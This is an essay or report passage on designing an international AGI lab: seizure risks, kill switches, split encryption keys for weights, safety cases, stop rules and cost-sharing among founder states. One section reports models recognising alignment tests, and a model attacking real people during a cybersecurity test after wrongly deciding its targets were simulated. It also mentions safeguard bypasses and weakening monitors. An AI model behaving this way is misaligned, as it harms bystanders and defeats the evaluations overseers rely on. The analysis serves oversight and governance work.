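Votes restrain a member only if it respects the result. MacAskill therefore proposes putting half of the project's computing power outside the United States, in one or more of the other founding countries. A government that seized the data centres in its own territory would then get at most half of the computing power. It might still get everything it wanted, because it would need only one working copy of the model.

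The leaders of every founding state would also have access to kill switches that disable the data centres. (Miotti used the same term for emergency procedures against a dangerous model, but these switches are meant for use against a disloyal member.) The plan does not specify whether one founder could act alone. If one could, and each of the nine had a 2% chance a year of using its switch needlessly, through error, a hacked system or a reckless leader, the lab would have a 17% chance of a needless shutdown each year. If any two had to act together, the chance would fall to 1.3%, provided their mistakes were independent. Their mistakes would not be independent during a crisis, because all nine would be reacting to the same rumours.

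A crisis would also give both sides a reason to act first. A founder that suspects a takeover would want to press its switch before the host can disconnect it. Knowing this, a host government that fears a shutdown has a motive to send in its engineers early, and their arrival would confirm the other founders' suspicions. A switch that pauses the machines is safer than one that destroys them, because people are slower to panic over a loss they can reverse.

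Disconnection is the easier problem to solve. Chip makers could build processors that stop working unless they receive a new permit each week, signed by enough founders. Cutting the cable would then shut the site down instead of freeing it from the founders' control. If the host seized half of a site the size of today's largest, it could use about 350,000 H100 chips for at most a week, or roughly 8 × 10^25 FLOP. The drawback is that a broken link could halt the lab's work, and a founder with a grievance could hold up the permit to get its way.

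The switches cannot deny the United States computing power, because the five companies that hold most of the world's AI compute are all American. If the weights had already left the lab, the government could run them on other machines, and disabling the lab would mostly hurt the other members. The switches can therefore delay a takeover, but the weights need separate protection.

MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept the switches. A footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes a milder version, in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy its own. If those fractions matched the founders' equity, the United States would keep 78% of the chips even if every other founder destroyed theirs.

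### Splitting the key to the weights

Threshold encryption locks the weights so that a set number of founders must agree to open them. MacAskill suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a standard method. Suppose the key is 7 and any two founders should be able to recover it. The lab draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each founder a different point on it, such as (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two founders can use their points to work out the line and find the 7. A single founder learns nothing about the key, because lines through one point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use enormous numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock, which removes any hints that ordinary arithmetic might leave.

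The lab uses a curve that takes six points to determine, so unlocking the weights requires six of the nine founders. Any four could keep the weights locked by refusing, because only five would be left. If four founders lost their shares, the weights would be locked permanently, so each founder needs a safe backup.

The United States has a veto over major decisions because nobody can reach two-thirds of the votes without it. But each founder holds one equal share of the key to the weights, so six of the other eight could open them without its consent, a problem the plan does not discuss. The United States might demand a second lock to which it alone held the key. That would be fair, since it would keep the American veto and still prevent the United States from opening the weights by itself.

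A split key protects stored weights well but would do little to protect a model in use, because the chips have to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. Once six founders have agreed to run a model, its weights may stay decrypted in the memory of thousands of chips for months. During training, the weights change every few seconds, which is too often for the lab to ask six governments for permission each time.

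Even if the weights were decrypted only inside the chips, a host state that seized the building could still copy the weights, because it would have the laboratories and time to take today's chips apart. It may not even need a copy, because it could leave the machines on and query the model itself.

The founders could instead place different layers of a model in different countries, so that no site ever held the whole model. This would make it slow to run. Light takes about 30 thousandths of a second to travel 6,000 kilometres through optical fibre, and each word-piece would need a round trip, so a model split across the Atlantic could produce at most about 16 word-pieces a second in any one conversation. Many researchers could accept that speed. But training would need far more traffic between the sites, and splitting the weights would break the one-building rule in the draft SL5 standard.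 For now, a designer can use split keys to protect finished models in storage, but has to assume that whoever hosts a running model could take it.

The members should decide in advance how they would respond if one of them seized the lab. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a specialised division that prepares detailed responses to internal power grabs, theft of the weights and threats of military action. For a joint lab, the response to a seizure could include cutting off chip supplies, which the Dutch, Japanese, South Koreans and Germans could credibly threaten to do. The cutoff would work slowly against a country that already owned most of the world's AI chips.

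### What a host state can do with its law

An international organisation usually signs an agreement with the country where it has its headquarters. Intelsat's permanent treaty gave it the legal power to own property, make contracts and go to court, and left its immunities to be set out in such an agreement. The joint lab's host should promise to keep its police out of the buildings, leave the computers and files alone, and not prosecute staff for their official work.

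These promises have some force. In 1988 a federal court in New York relied on the headquarters agreement to stop the American government from closing the Palestinian mission to the United Nations. But later that year the government refused Yasser Arafat a visa to speak at the UN, and the General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva. A joint lab could not move a data centre in the same way. Under American law, a later act of Congress also overrides an earlier treaty, so a treaty promise would not bind future Congresses.

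Immunity might not cover the lab's contractors either. Any American companies hired under MacAskill's proposal would remain subject to American law, whatever privileges their client has. Events in June 2026 show why this matters.

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, the Commerce Department ordered it to keep both from all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not immediately check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports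 that weaker models could find the same flaws.

The order was a private letter to one company. Washington had often sent such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. S&P Global (2026) reports that no other agency reviewed the order, and that the official in charge of export controls told Congress no such review was required. The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that in three earlier opinions the department had said using software over the internet was not an export. A customer with staff in Canada sued.

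On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 and restored access to it for Anthropic's foreign staff. It lifted the controls on 30 June, before the courts had settled the matter, and both models returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

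The episode shows that a host can cut off foreigners in an afternoon, without soldiers, while a lawsuit takes months. It does not prove that a host would break a treaty, because Anthropic had none to protect it. The same order could do more damage at a joint lab. Anthropic shut everyone out because it did not know who was foreign. A joint lab that had vetted all its staff would know, and could comply fully by locking out only the foreigners, which would leave the Americans in sole control.

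The treaty should therefore exempt the lab, its contractors and its staff from the members' export controls, and each member should write the exemption into its own law before the work starts. Intelsat struggled to get technical information from military satellite systems because of American arms-export rules, according to Forethought. Getting such information may be harder now. The Trump administration reportedly finished a framework for frontier models in early August 2026 but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, listed as unknown whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A country would want to know this before deciding whether to join a lab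 on American soil.

No host country will give up all its emergency powers, and sometimes the host would be right to stop a model. The treaty could let the host suspend a model for 72 hours, after which six founders would have to agree to an extension. Any suspension should apply equally to every nationality, so that the host gains nothing by raising a false alarm.

The draft treaty also lacks an exit clause, and it needs one. Under Intelsat's first treaty, a member could leave on three months' notice. If the host of half the data centres left on those terms, it would keep the buildings, the power supply and many of the staff without breaking any rule. A departing host should have to let the other members wipe the machines and remove the stored weights before its membership ends.

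### The case against a single lab

These precautions may be a poor substitute for having more than one lab. After the June 2026 order to Anthropic, its customers could still use its older models or switch to a competitor. The same order to a lab with an exclusive mandate would have cut everyone off from the most advanced AI. MacAskill accepts that well-regulated private companies would concentrate power less.

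His reply is mainly about the other alternative, a project run by the American government alone. He expects coalition members to insist on checks because each fears domination by the rest. He also argues that few leaders of democracies want to rule as dictators, so the middle-ranking leader in a group of democracies is much less likely to want this than a leader picked at random. To use made-up but generous numbers, if each of nine leaders independently had a 5% chance of wanting to rule as a dictator, the chance that six of them did would be about one in a million.

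That calculation holds only for decisions that actually require six founders to agree. Under MacAskill's plan, the United States makes the everyday decisions and hosts half the machines, so the 5% figure for one president still applies there. The coalition's protection against a takeover is limited by its weakest safeguard, which is currently the one on the running model.

A coalition also protects its members better than it protects anyone else. The nine founders have about 9% of the world's population, and MacAskill himself calls the selection unrepresentative and unjust. Forethought summarises another note on the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a world government in practice. According to the note, the project should be a coalition of democracies with temporary rules, and outsiders should receive major benefits and credible promises about their sovereignty. But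 if six founders agreed to break such a promise, they would have enough votes and keys to do it.

But private competition protects foreigners less than it seems to. The leading American companies answer to the same government, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 that June at Washington's request. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch". Their countries had no vote on its use. Even a minority share in a joint lab could be an improvement for a state without a leading AI company, as long as the host cannot ignore that share.

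The choice is harder for the world as a whole, because a monopoly removes alternatives that would be hard to rebuild. MacAskill has become less sure of his proposal. He writes in Forethought's newsletter that he now thinks it more likely that AI will improve itself less explosively than he feared, and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make it safe. If either is true, the world has less need of a monopoly, and the risk of creating one is harder to justify.

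Cautious founders would ban rival labs only after they had passed the exemptions into law, distributed the shares of the cryptographic key and rehearsed a seizure of the lab by its host. If the host's team obtained a working model during the rehearsal, the other members would still have their own companies to fall back on.

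## Making safety research come first

Even with locks and shared keys, six founders can still agree to run an unsafe model. MAGIC's safeguard is a rule that the lab must prove its models safe at their current level of capability before it builds more capable ones. Hausenloy and colleagues do not define what would count as proof, so a designer must decide that first.

### What "provably safe" could mean

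Engineers can prove that some software is correct by writing down exactly what a program should do and having a computer check that the code does it for every possible input. The French project CompCert did this for a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. Nobody can define harmful advice, or misleading a supervisor, that exactly, so a computer has nothing to check a language model against. Testing every input is also impractical, because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces could receive 10^50 different prompts of just ten word-pieces. Existing proofs for neural networks mostly cover small networks and narrow properties, such as an image classifier keeping its answer when someone alters the pixels slightly.

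A proof about the model's surroundings is more realistic. The lab could verify the small program that runs a one-way data link, which would rule out the weights leaving by that route, though a model could still persuade a guard to carry them out on a disk.

The lab could also settle for a statistical limit on how often a model fails. If it runs n independent tests and sees no failures, it can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. At that rate, a model that handles a million tasks a day could still fail 100 times a day.

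No developer has reached MAGIC's standard. Developers still cannot guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests leading models before their release. They can offer arguments about how likely this is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its argument on eight claims about misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. One claim is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about. Another is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to mitigate the catastrophic harm that unknown, pervasive misalignment could cause.

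If "very unlikely" means 5% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the remaining risk is 5% × 40%, or 2%. These percentages are invented, but they show how far such wording is from the standard in other dangerous industries. American regulators require nuclear reactor designers to show that the expected rate of large core meltdowns is less than one in 10,000 years.

Taken literally, MAGIC's rule would therefore keep the lab at its first step for a long time. The members would be tempted to weaken the meaning of "proof" when they most wanted a result, so they should agree on the standard before the lab has a model to judge. The best available standard is a safety case, a written argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated next step, such as letting 50 researchers use it on an isolated network.

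### Rules that can stop the work

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* contains a full set of rules for stopping work when the evidence is too weak. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse wrote it for a project run by the American government alone, so most of the rules need adjusting for a lab with many owners.

Technical teams would report to the board, the auditors and a risk-monitoring team every quarter, whenever a model showed an ability on a set list, and whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) grew by a set factor. In 2025 OpenAI's policy used a factor of two, Anthropic's four and Google DeepMind's six. If effective compute grew a thousandfold, a factor of two would produce about ten reports and a factor of six about four. The level that triggers a report should be well below the level that triggers a halt, so that the board has time to act.

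Urgent warnings would travel through a system like CRITIC, which American agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. A joint lab's warnings should reach every founder at the same time, because a host that heard first could lock the others out.

Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by telling one duty officer, who would have no contact with the model so that it could not manipulate them. The person who called the halt might have an hour to justify it to the auditors and risk monitors. Longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people, up to the board. Toyota gives its production-line workers a similar power to halt work.

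Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that a saboteur could abuse this rule. The danger is greater in a joint lab, where a government unhappy with the project could get its citizens on the staff to stop the machines. But each stop lasts at most an hour, so even if each of 500 technical staff raised one false alarm a year, the lab would lose less than 6% of its running time. The lab could also require anyone who has had two alarms rejected to find a co-signer from another country for further alarms.

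Planned stops matter more than emergency ones. The technical team would have to present a safety case, and win a supermajority of the board, at four kinds of checkpoint:

- before the main training run
- after it, before the later training that shapes the model's behaviour
- before anyone uses the model inside the lab
- before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power

The third checkpoint would help fill the gap in MacAskill's plan over who may use unreleased models.

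Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much stronger than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely. A Forethought research note proposes that the US pause for one month once AI crosses set capability thresholds, while governments meet to draft treaties. A month is enough time for a conference but probably not for the kind of breakthrough MAGIC would wait for. The lab's treaty should make restarting after a pause depend on new evidence rather than a set date.

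### A safety board that answers to many states

The board needs the power to block decisions. During the Manhattan Project, four physicists advised the committee that considered how to use the bomb, but their recommendations were not binding. Hastings-Woodhouse wants technical experts to be full members of the board, with legal authority from Congress to block training runs and internal uses of models. She also warns against treating every AI researcher as an expert on catastrophic risk. In one survey of 111 AI experts, most had not heard of basic concepts in AI safety.

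A joint lab's board would get its authority from the treaty, which should bind the lab's director, its contractors and the host state. The member countries also have to prevent their own governments from running the board. They could choose board members from a list drawn up by national science academies, appoint them for single long terms, and give up the right to instruct or recall them. Each board member should have one vote, whatever their country's equity stake in the lab.

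A high voting threshold gives some protection against bad judgement. Suppose each of nine board members has a 30% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe model. If their mistakes are independent, the board approves it 10% of the time under a simple majority rule and 2.5% of the time under a two-thirds rule. The benefit shrinks if all nine rely on the same flawed safety case, or if their governments are all impatient for the same product.

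The member states should set a joint lab's acceptable level of risk, rather than the board, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, because the choice depends on values as well as evidence, and their citizens would bear the consequences. The limit should apply to the project's total risk. If the board accepted a 1% chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint, the combined risk for five models with four checkpoints each would be 18%. Keeping the total below 1% would mean accepting no more than about 0.05% at each checkpoint. Nobody can measure a risk that small in AI today, so the figure is mainly useful for identifying safety cases that are more precise than their evidence supports.

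A separate team would estimate these risks at each checkpoint and forecast them several steps ahead. Its staff would not help choose what to build, since people who want to proceed tend to judge the risks acceptable. Auditors would check whether everyone had followed the rules and whether the rules worked.

The same separation should apply to intelligence about rivals. Several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the project less cautious. A joint lab would rely on its members to tell it whether someone outside was breaking the ban, and a member that wanted faster work could exaggerate. The board could require confirmation from a second country's intelligence service before treating such a claim as a reason to hurry.

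Finally, staff need a safe way to disagree. At the American nuclear regulator, a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews technical objections, and the employee can appeal. Hastings-Woodhouse would add a representative to argue the case so the employee can stay anonymous. American whistleblower law would not protect most employees of an international body, and a scientist on loan from a government might fear that objecting would hurt their career at home. The treaty should forbid members from punishing staff for raising objections, and give staff access to an independent tribunal that can award compensation.

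### When the model recognises the test

Safety cases rely heavily on tests, but passing a test is reassuring only if the model behaves the same way outside it. UK AISI found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test for misalignment).

This doesn't mean that the model changed its behaviour in 96% of cases. Anthropic has a narrower measure, based on tools that read a model's internal states. Those tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% for Opus 5, an earlier model. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without such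 an estimate, a board would not know how far to discount a good result.

In the worst case, a model misbehaves only when it detects no signs of a test, so the tests it recognizes provide no evidence of safety. A lab might run 10,000 tests, see no failures and conclude that the failure rate is below 0.03%. If the model detected signs of a test in 96% of them, just 400 are informative, and the lab can claim only that the rate is below 0.75%. Even this assumes that the 400 resemble real work, when they may just be the tests that were hardest to recognize.

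A model can also behave worse when it suspects it is being tested. In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task through software they might install. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the incident in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

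Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A safety board should adopt this rule and give less weight to good behaviour. The lab can make its tests more realistic by replaying tasks from its own daily work, but a model may get better at recognising tests faster than the lab can improve them.

The usual backup is to have a second AI read the first one's actions and written reasoning and block anything dangerous. This is getting harder too. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they expected. A safety case should therefore explain what would contain the model if both the tests and the monitor failed. If the technical team has no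 good answer, the model should not get the extra access.

Outside testers would help, but they currently depend on the developer's permission. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic left UK AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of its August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers expect different terms in future. A treaty could give testers a permanent right of access and let the safety board decide what to redact.

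### A safety budget that auditors can check

Researchers also need computing power to produce the evidence for a safety case. In July 2023 OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to its new Superalignment team, which would work on controlling AI smarter than people.

For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about six people who knew the team's work, and all of them said it never received close to 20%. It got far less, through the company's ordinary quarterly budgets, and managers routinely refused its requests for more. OpenAI disbanded the team in less than a year. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker in 2026 put the team's share at about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to his questions, but Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, complained publicly that it had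 struggled for compute.

The promise would have been hard to audit even if OpenAI had meant to keep it. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or a little for three years and most of it in the fourth. The promise also applied only to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If a lab's computing power triples every year, 20% of today's total is less than 7% of next year's and less than 1% of the total in three years.

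A joint lab could write the promise like this:

1. The lab counts every chip-hour it owns or rents each quarter, adjusted for the speed of the chip.
2. At least 20% goes to projects that the safety board's staff have classified as safety research.
3. Safety teams get the same mix of old and new chips as everyone else.
4. Managers record every request they refuse and give a reason.
5. Outside auditors check the scheduling records against the electricity meters and publish the result.
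6. After a shortfall, no frontier training run may start until the lab has repaid the missing hours.

A site with 700,000 H100 chips has about 1.5 billion chip-hours a quarter, so the safety share would be about 306 million. If the safety teams received only 1.5% of the total, the lab would owe them use of the whole site for 17 days. Handing over the site would delay the project that managers care about most, which gives them a reason to provide the safety share on time.

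The 20% figure comes from OpenAI, and nobody has shown that it is the right one. A fixed share may also be more than the safety teams can use, especially at first. They could lend the surplus to outside researchers through the "compute bank" that Hausenloy and colleagues suggest. The researchers would use the lab's machines remotely while staff monitored what they ran.

### The safety tax, and research that also raises capability

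The second clause will cause the most arguments, because much safety research also makes models more capable. For example, safety researchers helped develop the technique of training models on human ratings, which makes models better at following instructions and helped turn raw text predictors into products like ChatGPT. If managers decide what counts as safety, they can fill the 20% with work they wanted to do anyway.

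A joint lab could publish its tests, monitoring methods and incident reports widely but withhold new training methods until reviewers have considered how outsiders might use them. MAGIC would apply this kind of vetting even to research shared with signatories. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that a variety of independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one secretive lab.

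The safety tax is easier to judge as lost time. Suppose a safer design needs ten times the compute of an ordinary model with the same ability. If better methods halve the compute needed every eight months, ordinary developers take about 27 months to become ten times more efficient, so the safer lab is that far behind. MacAskill's plan to pay for training runs up to ten times larger would make up for about that much lost time. A lab that did this could use the safer design and still match its nearest rival, but it would have used up its whole lead.

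Nobody knows how high the safety tax would be for the designs that MAGIC favours. One of them, cognitive emulation, would imitate human reasoning to make the system's limits predictable. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that people have human-level minds and don't single-handedly wipe out humanity. This shows that safe systems of human ability are possible, but not that anyone can build one on a computer, or that it would stay safe if it became much more capable than a person.

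Under an exclusive mandate, the members would pay the tax by waiting longer for their benefits.

### Restricting mainly AI that does AI research

In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill suggests shortening the wait by changing the order in which AI abilities arrive, so that helpful ones come before dangerous ones. The joint lab would have a monopoly only on models that are above the compute limit and are also intended to automate AI research, design chips or produce technologies such as engineered viruses. Companies could build all other models.

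He singles out AI research because once AI can do all of it, each improvement speeds up the next, and people may have little time to respond. A system that is easy to control could soon be replaced by one that isn't, and a small lead over rivals could become overwhelming.

Governments would meanwhile encourage AI that helps people cope with rapid change. MacAskill's examples include forecasting, policy advice, ethical reasoning, education and finding treaties that benefit both sides. Governments could offer grants and prizes, or promise to buy a system that passes a set test. He expects companies to resist this plan less than a total ban, and outside countries to have less reason to race, because they would still get many advanced products. Some of those products would be worth giving to an adversary, such as an AI that finds good treaties, which is more useful if both sides have it.

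The two kinds of AI are hard to tell apart. Writing code, designing experiments and analysing data are useful in almost any business, and they also make up most of AI research. A company could aim in good faith for a forecasting system and end up with one that improves AI. MacAskill suggests two versions of the law. In one, a trusted company gets permission for a large training run and accepts oversight. In the other, the company needs no permission but breaks the law if the model meaningfully improves the automation of AI research. He compares this second version to the law against fraud, which applies even though no law can list every form of fraud. But a court can order a fraudster to repay the money, whereas punishing a company will not bring back a model that has already spread.

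Inspectors inside the few companies that can afford such training could catch many violations early, and the permit system gives them more time to do so. Neither version of the plan stops a customer from retraining a permitted model to do forbidden work. MacAskill names this as a main risk and is unsure whether the plan is technically feasible. The plan is much more likely to work if companies keep the weights on their own servers, where they can block retraining.

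Under this plan, the joint lab would hold the AI that could speed up its own development, so it would need strict internal limits. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to approve a plan for automated research and to cap how much faster the work can go. If AI made development 30 times faster, people might have to spend 30 times as many hours reviewing it. A lab with 100 full-time reviewers would then need 3,000, or would have to trust other AI systems to do most of the checking. The cap should therefore depend on how much work the reviewers can read.

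### An institute for safety research alone

The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues described in 2023 would avoid most of these problems by not racing to build frontier AI. Companies have a reason to spend too little on safety research because its results can help everyone, including competitors who paid nothing. This makes it a good candidate for public money. Several governments could together pay for large experiments that university groups cannot afford, and they would not need to ban anything first. They could also include rival states more easily, because the institute would have no frontier weights of its own to steal.

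The institute would still depend on companies for access to their best models and compete with them for safety researchers. It would also have no power to stop a dangerous training run, and companies could use its findings to make their own models more capable.

UK AISI already runs a small version of part of this idea through The Alignment Project, a global fund for independent research. OpenAI has given the fund $7.5 million. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, $7.5 million would rent the equivalent of the largest known data centre for about five hours. The fund can support theory and modest experiments, but frontier-scale research would need far more money or free access to companies' machines.

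An institute of this kind would be a sensible first stage for a joint lab. Its staff could develop tests, write safety cases for borrowed models and have a trial board judge those cases. If the board was unwilling to reject a weak case when little was at stake, the members would have good reason not to give it an exclusive mandate.

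## Sharing the cost among member states

A lab that builds frontier models needs tens of billions of dollars a year, whereas a safety institute could start on a few million. The lab's members have to keep paying even when the safety board has stopped the work and their money has produced no results.

### How big the bill is

Companies rarely publish the price of a frontier training run, so estimates vary. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, put a 2026 training programme in the hundreds of millions of dollars, while Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, puts one frontier run at about $1.5 billion. A lab costs much more than either figure. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research computing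 budget in 2024, and 12% and 23% at two smaller Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. At those ratios, a lab doing one $1.5 billion run a year would spend between $7 billion and $16 billion a year on research computing.

Companies also pay to serve their customers. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that quarterly rate, a joint lab with $100 billion a year would spend slightly more than the two companies combined.

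The firms that build the data centres spend far more than CERN or ITER. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, puts the combined 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX at up to $828 billion, though not all of it is for AI. CERN asks its members for about 1.23 billion Swiss francs (roughly $1.5 billion) in 2026, which would pay for one training run on Matsuoka's estimate. At that rate of capital spending, the five companies would spend as much as CERN's members contribute in a year every 16 hours, and ITER's whole estimated cost, more than €20 billion over three decades, in less than two weeks.

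In his plan for Forethought, MacAskill projects that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Other projections are lower. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of a $1.5 billion run would reach about $225 billion in 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* similarly expects the largest models of that year to need hundreds of billions of dollars. Matsuoka assumes slower growth in compute and projects $18 billion, or $38 billion if memory chips stay scarce.

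To reach $1 trillion, the cost would have to rise about fivefold a year. Training compute has been growing at that rate, but the amount of AI computing a dollar buys has also grown about 49% a year since 2023. The cost would therefore reach roughly $1 trillion only if chips stopped getting cheaper.

The trillion-dollar figure makes more sense as the price of a site. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) prices clusters of chips separately from training runs, and the item in its top bracket, above $1 trillion, is a cluster. Its owner could use it for many runs. But even on Matsuoka's figures, the runs in MacAskill's plan, which are ten times larger, would cost $180 billion to $380 billion. A designer should plan for costs that might grow a hundredfold or hardly at all. Epoch AI notes that AI capital spending is already close to 1% of world output, and doubts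 that frontier compute can keep growing at its recent pace unless AI speeds up the whole economy.

### Four ways to divide a bill

Under CERN's founding convention, each member state's share of the costs is based on its average net national income over three recent years, up to a maximum of 25%. In 2026 Germany pays 20.4% and France 13.0%. CERN's finance committee checks the calculation before the Council approves it, so member states have little to negotiate each year. The cap works because no European economy is far larger than the others. With the same cap, the United States would pay 25% of the costs among MacAskill's nine founding states, although it has about 60% of their combined income.

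ITER's members pay fixed shares of its construction cost. The European Union, as host, pays 45.5%, and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States pay 9.1% each. They deliver most of this as parts. The members agreed on a credit value for each part in advance, and a member earns that credit by delivering the part, whatever it cost to make. A member that runs over budget therefore pays for its own overrun, and most of its money stays with its own industry.

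MacAskill's draft treaty also allows payment in goods and services. South Korea might offer memory, which makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, according to Epoch AI. Fixed credits would work badly for memory because its price can change quickly. Matsuoka reports that contract prices for ordinary memory rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026. If South Korea had promised $4 billion worth of memory at the old price, the same chips would have been worth $7.6 billion three months later, giving South Korea a strong reason to sell them to someone else first.

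Intelsat treated its members as investors. According to Forethought, they put in capital, paid to use the satellites and received a return. Under the permanent rules, each member's investment was based on its use of the system, and members whose share grew paid those whose share fell.

Funding the lab through members' investments suits a lab with something to sell. If members had invested $500 billion over five years and expected a return of 10% a year, the lab would need an annual profit of $50 billion. By comparison, Anthropic's revenue, before costs, was reportedly running at about $45 billion a year in May 2026. A lab like MAGIC might release nothing for years, and members who had joined for the profit would press it to hurry.

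A levy on the AI industry would partly bypass national treasuries. Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea set a precedent by paying into international funds that compensate victims of tanker spills. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, several banks expect AI capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027, so a 10% charge would raise $100 billion. A charge on AI revenue would raise much less for now, since 10% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in May was only $4.5 billion.

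Chips are also easier to count than revenue, because so few companies make them. But most of the buyers are American, and the US government would see the levy as a tax on its own firms. The lab would also earn more when chip sales rose, which is an awkward incentive for a body meant to limit how people use them.

### Dividing $100 billion among nine founders

MacAskill would give the United States 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them, with each founder investing in proportion to its share. Until someone else buys in, the United States would pay 52 ÷ 67 of the bill, or 78%. He doesn't say how the other eight would divide their 15%, so the table shows two possibilities. The GDP figures are the International Monetary Fund's estimates for 2025, rounded, and the bills are in billions of dollars a year.

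| Founder | GDP ($ trillion) | Bill by GDP | Bill by equity, the eight divide theirs by GDP | Bill by equity, the eight divide theirs equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 30.6 | 59.5 | 77.6 | 77.6 |
| Germany | 5.0 | 9.7 | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| Japan | 4.3 | 8.4 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Britain | 4.0 | 7.8 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| Canada | 2.3 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| South Korea | 1.9 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Australia | 1.8 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
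| Netherlands | 1.3 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| New Zealand | 0.26 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.8 |

Dividing the cost by GDP would charge every founder 0.19% of its GDP. The United States would pay $18 billion a year less under this rule than under the equity rule, and the other eight founders together would pay $18 billion more. An equal split would be unreasonable for New Zealand, which would pay more than 1% of its GDP, close to what it spends on defence.

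The equity each founder receives matters more than the cash it pays, because equity carries votes and profits. The United States is in effect paying the extra $18 billion for control. If the founders paid in proportion to GDP and received equity in proportion to what they paid, the United States would own about 40% of the whole project and lose its majority. If they paid in proportion to GDP but kept the 52-to-15 equity split, the other eight would pay 40% of the bill for 22% of the founders' equity, and their parliaments would rightly object.

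The American bill falls as newcomers buy the 23% that is for sale. Once all of it is sold, the paying owners would hold 90%, because the 10% reserved for states in good standing brings in no money. The United States would then pay 52 ÷ 90 of the total, or $58 billion, which is almost exactly what it would pay if costs were split by GDP.

The founders could afford all of these contributions except New Zealand's equal share. The larger US figure is less than 8% of the roughly $1 trillion the United States is spending on defence this fiscal year. The harder problem is getting nine legislatures to pay on time every year for a decade.

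### Late payers and leavers

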